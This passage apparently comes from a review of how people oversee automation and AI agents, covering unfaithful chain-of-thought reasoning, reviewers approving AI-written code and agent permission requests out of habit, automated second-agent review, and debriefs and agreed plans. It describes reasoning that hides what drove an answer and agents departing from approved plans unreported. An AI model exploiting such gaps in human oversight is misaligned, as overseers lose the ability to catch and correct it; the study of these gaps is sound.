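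Ordinary language may work better. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's trust in a language model and made their own answers more accurate. But the tone has to match the model's actual chance of being wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which examines how tone affects trust in displayed reasoning, cites research showing that people often judge an explanation by how plausible it sounds instead of whether it is correct. A confident tone on a wrong answer would then steer them away from checking where they need to, as the "highly confident" labels did in the vehicle task.

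### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Overseers may want to use displayed reasoning to learn what made the system give an answer, as well as to judge the answer itself. The reasoning may not contain this information. Researchers call reasoning "unfaithful" when it omits or misrepresents what determined the answer.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer. A language model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again after the researchers add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If it switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments such hints shifted models' answers even when the reasoning never mentioned them. It describes several ways this could happen. For example, the hint might produce a plainly illogical step, which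 a careful reader could catch, or it might bias many steps slightly, so that each one looks reasonable.

This matters little when the reader can verify the answer from the text, as with a proof, but much more when the answer is a judgement. Suppose a program moves an emergency patient down the queue and displays two reasons, his age and his normal blood pressure, but the ranking actually changed because someone on the previous shift had written "probably anxious" in his notes. The nurse spends a minute checking his age and blood pressure and finds both correct, but she still doesn't know about the note. She may even trust the ranking more than if she had seen no reasons.

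Researchers disagree about how often displayed reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint in a final comparison even though the hint had no influence, so searching the text for the hint can mislead in both directions. The paper's experiments used three fairly small models, and the largest models may behave differently. Even if the argument is right, it gives the nurse little help, because reasoning that reflects the note's influence without mentioning it doesn't tell her that the note was what mattered.

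The researchers discovered the effect of hints by changing the input and comparing the answers, not by reading more carefully. A hospital could do the same by running the program again without the note and seeing whether the patient moved up the queue. This might take only seconds, and nobody would have to read the program's reasoning, but the nurse would first have to suspect that the note had affected the patient's place.

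## Observations of people reviewing the work of AI agents

In the experiments on explanations, researchers decided how many answers each person had to judge, but at work the number depends on how much the machine produces. Many programmers now use AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. These agents can produce code much faster than a colleague can read it. A programmer who supervises an agent has to judge the finished code and the actions the agent asks permission to take. Software companies keep records of both, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months instead of a single session.

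### More code than people can review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company before and after it set a target for output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. The company gave the researchers its records of code changes and AI use, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

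In early 2025, each active developer wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of other developers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

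| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These are shares of a growing total, so they don't mean that people did less reviewing. If we multiply them by the growth in volume, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Like the operator whose company raised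 her volume from 12 claims an hour to 60, reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close work, and the remaining pull requests got a quick approval or only a machine's check.

A reviewer who approves work without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong. The records don't include reading time, so the share of approvals with comments is only a rough measure of how thorough the reviews were.

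He and colleagues measured the time from the first human review of a pull request to a decision. After the company set its target, this took about 20 percent longer for AI-written pull requests than for other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written pull requests also received about 9 percent more comments from people, but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret the delay as a bottleneck in review, but the measure includes waiting time, so reviewers may have spent longer reading or may have taken longer to return to the work.

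At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure then fell, but among pull requests that received a human comment it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The company therefore got faster mainly by putting fewer changes through review that included human comments.

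### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though we might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting more faults through. Developers who submitted AI-written pull requests were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature, once He and colleagues allowed for how busy those developers were. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly steady, falling from 91 to 85 percent, but this is weak evidence about quality because the reviews used to decide what to merge had also changed.

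He and colleagues treat the revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other downsides. The rate is weaker evidence about review, because a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The invented figures below show how the rate could stay flat while review got much worse.

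| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes among them | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes that reviewers stop | 60 | 60 |
| Faulty changes that reach the shared code | 40 | 140 |
| Changes that developers later revert | 20 | 40 |
| Reverts as a share of proposed changes | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes that remain | 20 | 100 |

The reviewers in this example have the same capacity as before, so they catch 30 percent of the faulty changes instead of 60 percent. Developers also notice a smaller share of the faults that get through, as they might if fewer of them had read the code, so the revert rate doesn't rise even though five times as many faults remain.

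At the real company, AI-written code may have contained fewer faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. In either case, a flat revert rate would reflect good results even though people were checking less. The rate depends on how well the code was written, how well it was reviewed and how well faults were detected later, so it doesn't measure any one of these alone. To test the review alone, the company could plant known faults in a sample of changes and count how many the reviewers catch, or ask an experienced engineer with plenty of time to re-examine a random sample of the changes that colleagues approved without comment.

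The study also had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code became to maintain, and those problems may take longer than a few months to appear. It covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on their reviewers.

### Approving an agent's actions

Someone reviewing an agent's code can miss harm the agent did while writing it. An agent fixing a login page might ask to delete a folder or read a file of passwords, and neither action would necessarily show up in the finished code. Coding agents therefore often ask for permission before acting, which gives the operator a chance to prevent damage but also interrupts her.

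Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work.

These rates cover only the requests that users still see. Many people turn some or all of them off, more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study of usage records, says new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, says this rises to more than 40 percent among people with at least 750 sessions. It adds that the rate at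 which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from about 5 to 9 percent.

Experienced users may have stopped approving each step because they prefer to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. But they may also give it longer and harder tasks, which offer more reasons to interrupt. According to Anthropic's text in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, part of the trend may reflect people setting up the product the way they wanted it, since Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes its settings. People who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

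Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by asking people for approval less often. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced an option in its coding agent, Codex, that sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions with this option stop for a person about 200 times less often. In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The second agent approved 713 of them and rejected 7, and only 3 of those rejections led to a question for the user. In August, Anthropic made a similar automated check the default for its individual and team plans, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

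Both companies gave reviewer fatigue as a reason. They had also found that users were avoiding the requests in risky ways. Some, for example, had told the agent never to ask about commands that begin with "python", which can run almost any program. Requests meant to protect users can therefore lead them to remove more protection than they would have if the agent had asked less often.

### Habit or justified trust

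A high approval rate may mean that users approve out of habit, or that the agent rarely asks for anything harmful. Boredom would not explain, for example, why OpenAI's second agent approved 99 percent of the requests it reviewed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user rejects 9 of those and, to be safe, 21 harmless ones. Another user rejects 30 requests at random without reading any. Both approve 97 percent of requests, but the second user will probably stop none of the dangerous ones.

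An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides more direct evidence of habit. The testers used the coding agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

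The fall resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but people who click through requests quickly may see more of them, so part of the fall could reflect differences between testers. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic, which used the result to support a change to its own product, doesn't report how often testers rejected safe requests, so we can't calculate their sensitivity. Still, most people who had read a clearly dangerous command would presumably have rejected it, so the result strongly suggests that most testers weren't reading the requests.

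Surveys of working programmers suggest that they are more selective than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they look more closely when an agent asks to write or delete something or to gain more control over the computer. This is a sensible use of limited attention, since reading a file usually does less damage than deleting it.

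These answers show what people believe they do, and the testers' results give reason to doubt them. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People explicitly approved, at the time, most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

In a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) found several signs that people's attention doesn't follow the risk very closely. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close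 review than those who didn't (70 percent compared with 43 percent). People who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving without close review more often for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

Developers who use agents heavily might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the link between the two remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is still only a correlation, and some of these developers may have had good reasons not to look, such as working on a copy of the system where nothing could do lasting damage.

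Skipping a request can be reasonable under Moray and Inagaki's argument about sensible monitoring. If reading a request takes 10 seconds and repairing the damage from a dangerous command would take 10 hours, reading every request saves time only if more than one in 3,600 is dangerous. OpenAI's second agent rejected about one in 100. If even one in 30 of those rejections prevented that much damage, reading every request would have saved users time. But nobody has published how much damage the rejected actions would have caused, and the rate of dangerous requests will differ between workplaces.

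To separate habit from justified trust, researchers could place harmful requests of varying seriousness at random points in people's normal work and count how many safe requests people reject. They could also record how long users take to answer each request. The most informative test might be to replace the agent with a less reliable one that looks the same. Users whose trust depends on the agent's record should become more careful after its first few mistakes, while those who approve out of habit will carry on as before. The habitual users' attention will depend more on how many requests they have already answered that day.

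### Fatigue from supervising agents

Developers can find agents helpful and still find them demanding to supervise. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents were in both groups. The most demanding activities were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59 percent), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58 percent), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57 percent).

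These answers are compatible if the agent removes more work than it adds but leaves the developer with the harder part. Writing a routine function can be restful, but a day that once alternated between easy and difficult work may now consist mostly of judging unfamiliar code. One developer told the researchers that this changes "how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week". A questionnaire that measures only total workload would not detect this change.

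More than two-thirds of the developers also agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to report less satisfaction with their work and more doubt about their own way of working. The correlations were moderate (about 0.34 and 0.37) and can't show whether monitoring caused the dissatisfaction or unhappy developers found everything more demanding.

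Supervising several agents adds the problem of knowing what each one is doing. In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, a programmer reported not really being able to see what the main agent's subagents were doing or what instructions they had. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91 percent of respondents used at least two different agents, but not necessarily at the same time, so the results can't show how the strain grows with each additional agent.

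Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey panel, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses. The sample therefore doesn't represent developers in general, and each person answered only once, from memory. A diary study could show whether fatigue builds up during the day and whether careless approvals follow it, by asking developers several times a day how many agents they are running, how tired they are and what they have just approved.

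### Alerts in security operations

Security analysts had too much automated output to review before AI agents arrived. Their software watches a company's network and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI. Teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67 percent of them, and reported that 83 percent were false alarms.

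On these figures, a team could act on about 1,480 alerts a day, and only about 760 were real, so it could have handled every real alert if it had known which ones they were. If it picked alerts at random, it would miss about two-thirds of the real ones. Analysts do better than chance by learning which types of alert usually have a harmless local explanation, but they may miss an attack that resembles one of those types. The figures are averages from a company that sells security software, and they are based on teams' own reports rather than researchers' observations.

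Hospitals have a similar problem. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which between 85 and 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid and intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Nurses who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones.

Programmers drift towards approving every permission request because almost all of them are safe, while security analysts drift towards ignoring alerts because most are false. Both habits usually give the right answer, so an operator can go a long time without checking and face no consequences. The rare case that matters looks like all the others unless the operator examines it.

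AI agents now investigate some alerts and write out their reasoning for the analyst to review. This could save her from gathering evidence, but it also gives her more to read. Conklin and colleagues argue that on a submarine, where one technician may watch a network of nearly a thousand devices, such reasoning arrives faster than anyone can read it. They propose showing the technician fewer items when the vessel's instruments suggest the crew is busy. They haven't tested this, and their paper contains no new measurements of people at work.

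Singh and colleagues (2025) followed analysts in a working security centre over time. The analysts mostly used language models to make sense of an alert and gather its context, and made the final decision themselves. Singh and colleagues recommend that such systems show analysts evidence instead of recommendations. This fits the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which source paragraphs helped people catch errors far better than a language model's explanation did.

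## Explaining the automation before or after the work

Miller objects that operators can't absorb explanations while automation is supposed to be saving them work. He proposes explaining the automation before or after the task instead, including through training, planning and debriefing, when operators usually have more attention to spare. He calls this displaced transparency. For example, a security analyst responding to an attack has little time to read why an AI agent dismissed an alert, but she could read the reasons the next morning, or decide a week earlier which alerts the agent may dismiss.

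The automation can be explained before or after the work because much of the information a display should show under the SAT model doesn't change from moment to moment. An agent's goals, constraints and usual mistakes are often the same during a flight as at the briefing. The automatic throttle rule that caught out most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study is also fixed, so an instructor can explain it on the ground.

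### What a supervisor learns from an agreed plan

Miller's main example is a reconnaissance mission. Before the mission, a supervisor and a subordinate, which could be an uncrewed aircraft, agree on a plan. The aircraft will spend the first hour flying to the search area and the second hour searching. If it has found a target by then, it will stay and monitor the target for another hour. If not, it will fly on to the exit point.

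Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor has heard nothing, but she still knows that the aircraft is on its way and roughly where it is (Level 1), that its purpose is to search (Level 2) and that the search will start in 15 minutes (Level 3). The table uses illustrative times to show how much she can work out from very short messages later on.

| Message | What the supervisor can work out |
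|---|---|
| 1:30, "Target found" | The aircraft will stay to monitor the target from 2:00 to 3:00 |
| 2:10, "Monitoring" | It found a target during the search, even if she missed the earlier message |
| 2:20, "Fuel leak" | It will have to stop monitoring, and she knows roughly where it is and how far it must fly to get home |

Miller compares someone who knows the plan with an observer who can see everything that happens but doesn't know the plan. Even a headwind means little to the observer until someone explains how it affects the mission. The observer needs all three levels of information in every report, while the person who knows the plan needs to hear only about departures from it and perhaps get an occasional confirmation.

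The supervisor still had to understand the mission, but she did that work before takeoff. It may have taken more effort in total, because she also had to learn about branches that the aircraft never followed. She can still benefit, since she can usually spare a minute of attention more easily on the ground than during a busy flight.

Miller acknowledges that her picture can be wrong if nobody reports a departure from the plan. Radio silence could mean that everything is going to plan, that the link has failed, or that the aircraft is off course but hasn't detected it. Regular confirmations would reveal a failed link, but an aircraft with a faulty position sensor would keep confirming that it was on course.

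### Delegation by named plans

Working out a full plan before every task would take a long time, so Miller and Parasuraman propose a playbook, a collection of named plans that both the supervisor and the machine know. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) explains the idea with the "Hail Mary" play from American football, in which many players run as far down the field as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name specifies the goal and the general method, but not who runs where or who receives the ball. A captain can call the play in two words or take longer and give four players exact routes.

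*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) applies this to an uncrewed aircraft. A play called "Overfly target" sends an aircraft with a suitable sensor close to a target to take images. The play consists of smaller tasks, such as taking off and flying to the target, and the flight consists of a series of waypoints. An operator can call the whole play and let the software plan the details, or give it one waypoint at a time. Calling the whole play saves her more work, but she then needs a good idea of how the software usually fills in the details.

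The operator also decides how much authority to delegate. Miller lists seven levels, two of which correspond closely to explaining before and after the work. Under "approval", the machine submits a plan and can't act until she accepts it. Under "inform", it acts on its own but has to report what it did, and Miller thinks reporting may make most sense after the work is finished. She can set a different level for each part of a play, for example by approving the choice of aircraft but leaving the route entirely to the software.

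An agreed play also clarifies what deserves an interruption. Miller gives the example of a senior anaesthetist who supervises several others. She reviews their plans at the start and then hears periodic updates, but they may interrupt her if something differs significantly from what she expects.

No play can cover everything, because an instruction that anticipated every possibility would be a computer program. The rest depends on assumptions that both sides share, which Miller calls the "backplane". A football captain, for example, doesn't have to tell his players not to shoot their opponents. Engineers can build some of these assumptions into a machine, for instance by programming an aircraft to fly to a set point if it loses its control signal. Miller also proposes that the software warn the pilot before starting a play that would use up the fuel reserve. But people find it hard to write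 down everything they take for granted, and an operator may not discover a missing assumption until the machine violates it.

A machine can surprise its operator even when it pursues the right goal. Kox (2024) points out that a robot with a goal but no fixed method can adapt to changing events, but that a person who doesn't understand what it is doing may lose trust and want to take over. An operator who did so would take back the work even though nothing had gone wrong.

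### Explanation as the repair of a mismatch

Miller explains why a shared plan reduces the need for communication by drawing on work by Kambhampati, Chakraborti and colleagues, who study how planning software can explain itself. In their account, a person and a machine each have a model of the task, and an explanation is needed only where the two models differ. They call bringing the models back into line "model reconciliation" and contrast it with a "soliloquy", in which the machine presents its reasoning in its own terms, regardless of what the listener already knows.

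If the supervisor in the reconnaissance example missed the report of a target, she expects the aircraft to leave at 2:00 and is surprised when it stays. She asks why it is monitoring and gets the answer "target found". In a soliloquy, she would have to find those two words in an account of the route, the fuel and the search pattern.

To give such a short answer, the machine needs information about what the supervisor believes. Chakraborti and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their software a machine-readable model of a simulated person. Miller also cites an experiment by Talamadupula and colleagues, in which a robot became 44 to 75 percent better at avoiding conflicts over shared resources when it modelled a person's likely reasoning. This analytical experiment examined the robot's decisions, so it doesn't show that people understood the robot better or had less work.

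Model reconciliation also depends on someone noticing the mismatch. People rarely ask for an explanation when they believe they already understand what is happening. The Airbus crew at Bangalore, for instance, had no reason to ask about a mode change they didn't know had occurred.

### Evidence from human teams

Most of Miller's evidence that displaced explanations work comes from teams of people. He cites a 1999 study by Entin and Serfaty to support the claim that high-performing teams often communicate less, and less explicitly, than poorly integrated ones, especially in high-stakes work. He attributes this to experienced teams having trained together, which has already given their members similar models of the task.

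If that is right, a manager can't improve a team by telling its members to talk less. In Norman's Cape Cod example, the captain's habitual silence helped hide his incapacity. Likewise, a quiet machine is safe only if the operator has a good mental model of it and would find out when something went wrong.

The evidence on debriefing is more substantial. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 participants, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs improved effectiveness by an average of 0.67 standard deviations compared with a control group. If scores follow a normal curve, an average person or team with a debrief would do better than about 75 percent of those without one. Miller reports the improvement as approximately 25 percent, which probably refers to the move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not a 25 percent increase in scores.

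These results may not carry over fully to machines. When a crew discusses a mistake, the person who made it can act differently next time. An operator may learn a good deal about a machine from its log, but the machine will repeat its mistake unless someone changes its settings, instructions or software. The meta-analysis also measured effectiveness in general, and some of the gain may come from people reflecting on their own errors rather than from learning to predict a partner or catch its mistakes.

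In some respects, machines are easier to debrief than people. A machine can record each action as it happens, whereas people forget and give reasons that don't match how they decided. If fifty aircraft run the same software, a lesson from one flight may apply to all of them. Miller wrote in 2014 that machines had so far never tried to mislead their supervisors about whether they were following instructions. But an account can mislead without intent, and a language model's stated reasoning may omit what determined its answer.

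People can also learn the wrong lesson from debriefs. Miller mentions groupthink and the "normalisation of deviance", in which a group comes to accept a warning sign as ordinary. An operator who sees the same odd reading in a hundred uneventful logs may come to see it as normal.

### Tests with automation

Few studies have directly tested explaining automation before or after the work rather than during it. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) studied people's first drive with an automated vehicle. Malfunctions and requests to take over temporarily reduced trust, which recovered as the drive continued without errors. Giving people transparent information before the drive, including the system's limitations, prevented the drop. This suggests that people can use an advance explanation to make sense of a later failure. But a driver whose trust holds steady after a malfunction won't necessarily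 oversee the system well or notice the next malfunction sooner.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tested an advance explanation more directly in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the experiment on compliance with automated advice. In it, 72 psychology students used advice from a program called Caskade to steer a simulated ship away from a collision. Sixteen seconds into each trial, Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change of course. The participant then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. After the manoeuvre, the participant saw a score for its safety, efficiency and compliance with the rules.

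Caskade scored each possible turn on three factors: how closely the ships would pass, how far the ship would stray from its route, and whether the turn followed the rule of turning right to pass behind the other vessel. It gave each factor a penalty from 0 to 1, added the penalties and recommended the turn with the lower total. Before they started, participants learned about the three factors but not the formula. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of the 40 trials and was wrong in four of those. Participants knew only that it was reliable but not perfect.

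Every participant received the advance explanation, so Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with those of a 2020 experiment by Wickens and others, in which Caskade did not account for the right-turn rule. The article by Pharmer and colleagues gives two different figures for some of the 2020 results.

| Measure | 2020 experiment | With the advance explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn recommendations accepted | 66% or 71% | 72% |
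| Left-turn recommendations accepted | 48% or 63% | 61% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 85% | 68% |

Pharmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation made people more willing to accept a left turn, because they knew Caskade had taken the rule into account before recommending a turn that went against it. That is plausible if the lower figures are the right comparison. Compared with the higher figures, overall acceptance hardly changed and acceptance of left turns fell slightly. The algorithm also changed when the explanation was added, so any real change in acceptance could have come from the new advice.

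Even after acceptance of wrong advice fell, participants accepted nearly as much of it (68 percent) as of the right advice (72 percent), so they had little ability to tell the two apart. The article is also inconsistent about safety. According to the discussion of the first experiment, safety improved compared with 2020, but according to the general discussion, it did not.

The second experiment, with 56 students, tested information given during the task. Everyone received the advance explanation, and half also saw a confidence figure for each of Caskade's recommendations. This time, 8 of the 32 turn recommendations were wrong. The figures made no significant difference to trust, safety or how often people accepted right or wrong advice. A Bayesian test of overall acceptance favoured "no difference" by about three to one, which is modest evidence.

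This may be because participants could easily overlook the small difference in the confidence displayed for easy and hard problems. The display showed 75 to 80 percent on easy problems, where Caskade was always right, and 65 to 69 percent on hard ones, where it was wrong about 41 percent of the time. People in both groups accepted Caskade's advice less often on hard problems (64 percent) than on easy ones (81 percent). Pharmer and colleagues think the feedback after each trial taught participants where Caskade failed. If so, information given after the action helped people judge later advice, as Miller would predict.

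However, it is unclear how dangerous Caskade's mistakes were. Participants' ships passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels when they accepted advice that the researchers counted as wrong, but only about 21 pixels when they rejected it. The advice may have been wrong mainly because it was inefficient or broke the right-turn rule, or the published table may contain an error. Either way, these trials are weak evidence about whether people would stop a dangerous manoeuvre.

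The experiments also didn't measure workload, and nobody compared giving the same information before the task with giving it during the task. We therefore don't know whether explaining beforehand gives an operator the same understanding with less effort at the critical moment. Miller has sketched a test in which a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms. Researchers could vary what the person and the robot each know about where the kits are and how the robot decides. Miller predicts that people who have reconciled their models with the robot's in advance will need less time and effort to understand it, even when something unexpected happens.

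In a later chapter of *Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Miller argues for a "lifecycle perspective" on how people work with automation. The chapter connects displaced transparency with three ways of forming trust that Lee and See described in 2004: by understanding how something works, by analogy with familiar things and by feeling. On this view, an operator's trust in a machine depends on her training and past debriefs as well as the display in front of her. If so, an experiment with students who first used a program an hour earlier would miss much of what shapes a professional's judgement.

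### Late explanations and outdated plans

A debrief comes too late to prevent the error it explains, but it can still prevent harm that would occur later. The recruiter whose program sorts applications overnight can correct a mistake because she reads the explanation before the sorting has consequences. The operator of the resin controller can only protect the next batch. Organisations can therefore make debriefs more useful by delaying the effects of automated decisions where a delay does no harm.

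Advance plans have the opposite weakness, because events may depart from them. A supervisor who expects the aircraft to be searching may read an ambiguous signal as part of the search, where an observer without a plan would have kept an open mind. She can prepare for more contingencies, but each one takes time to learn and most will never happen. Miller doesn't settle how much planning is worthwhile and expects it to depend on the setting.

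Software updates can also make an operator's knowledge outdated. If a two-hour training session saves a nurse five minutes on every busy shift, she recovers the time after 24 busy shifts. If an update changes the program after 12, she has recovered only half of it. The session may still have been worthwhile, since it took time from quiet hours to save minutes in a rush. But what she learned may now mislead her. If she learned that the ranking program ignores colleagues' written notes, she may not think to check them after an update makes the program use them. After an update, an operator needs to know what changed more than she needs a general reminder of how the program works.

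### Plans and logs in AI agents

Programmers already use displaced transparency with AI agents. An agent can propose a plan before changing any code, such as editing two files to repair a login page, then adding and running a test. The programmer approves the plan, rejects it or asks for changes. When the agent finishes, she can read a log of its actions and examine the code. In Miller's terms, this combines approval before the work with a report after it.

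An operator may need one minute to read a plan for ten minutes of work, and she can read it before turning to another task. The plan also shows her the purpose of the work, which is hard to judge from a single request to run a command. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

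A short plan leaves out many details that could cause harm. The programmer might approve "update the login library" without knowing that the installation also runs a script from the internet. She might not think to forbid the agent from deleting old user accounts, because a colleague would never do that without asking. These are gaps in Miller's backplane. A longer plan would close some of them but would take longer to read.

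Approval is also less useful if the agent departs from the plan without reporting it. When a test fails, for example, the agent may try a workaround that edits a third file. The agent might treat this as part of repairing the login page, while the programmer would consider it a new decision. A separate program could stop the agent before it changes any file outside the approved plan. The programmer would then not have to rely on the agent to recognise its own departures, although the program could enforce only precisely stated limits.

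A log has the same limits as any other debrief. The programmer can discard bad code before it reaches users, but she can't recall an email the agent has sent to customers. She also needs time to read the log. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied didn't have to keep pace with the AI, and they still left a growing share of the code unreviewed. Miller's solution suits an operator with busy and quiet periods, such as a pilot who has an hour for a debrief after landing. If a programmer's agents produce ten hours of reading every day, she has no quiet period to catch up.

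## Showing less, on request or only when needed

When an operator has no quiet period for reading, a designer has to give her less to read. The designer can shorten each explanation, show it only when she asks, use software to estimate when she has attention to spare, or interrupt her only about unusual cases. Each method saves attention by leaving something out, and fails when it leaves out information she needs.

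### Compressing the explanation

Suppose a delivery robot values some squares of a warehouse floor more than others, and its supervisor needs to know which. A complete explanation would list the value of every square. A shorter one, such as "avoid the loading bay, anywhere else is fine", would group squares with similar values. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses information theory to find groupings that are short but still useful.

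Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for the grouping Z that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail (which square it is), Y is what the supervisor wants to predict (the square's value) and Z is the group that contains the square. I(Y;Z) is the explanation's informativeness, or how much the group reveals about the value. I(X;Z) is its complexity, or how much of the full detail the group keeps. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The designer chooses β, which sets how heavily complexity counts against an explanation.

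As an invented example, take eight equally likely squares, four good and four bad, and set β to 0.25.

| Explanation | Informativeness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All squares in one group | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Good squares and bad squares | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.75 |
| Left half and right half, with two good squares in each | 0 bits | 1 bit | −0.25 |
| Every square separately | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.25 |

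The division into good and bad squares scores best. The division into left and right is just as complex but useless, so a short explanation isn't necessarily efficient. If β is above 1, the highest-scoring explanation puts all the squares in one group, and the supervisor learns nothing from it. The designer can't work out the right β from the formula, because it depends on what else the supervisor has to do.

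Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. Participants recruited online studied maps that divided a five-by-five grid, or a chart of colours, into one to eight regions. They ranked features by their importance to the reward, drew the path that would collect the most reward and filled in the NASA-TLX. The researchers used distortion, the average squared error in predicting a reward from its group, instead of informativeness. They included some poor groupings so that distortion and complexity could vary separately. The analysis covered 45 people in each task, and the table shows the correlations for each pattern of rewards.

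| Pattern of rewards | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, changing smoothly | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24, not significant |
| Colours, changing in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18, not significant |

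People understood the rewards better when the map had less distortion, especially in the grid. The evidence on workload is weaker. More complex maps correlated with higher workload in all four cases, but only one correlation was significant by itself. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two patterns in each task and accounted for differences between people, the link was significant in both tasks. They suggest that the path scores were worse for colours partly because participants had to apply what they learned from the map to a separate grid.

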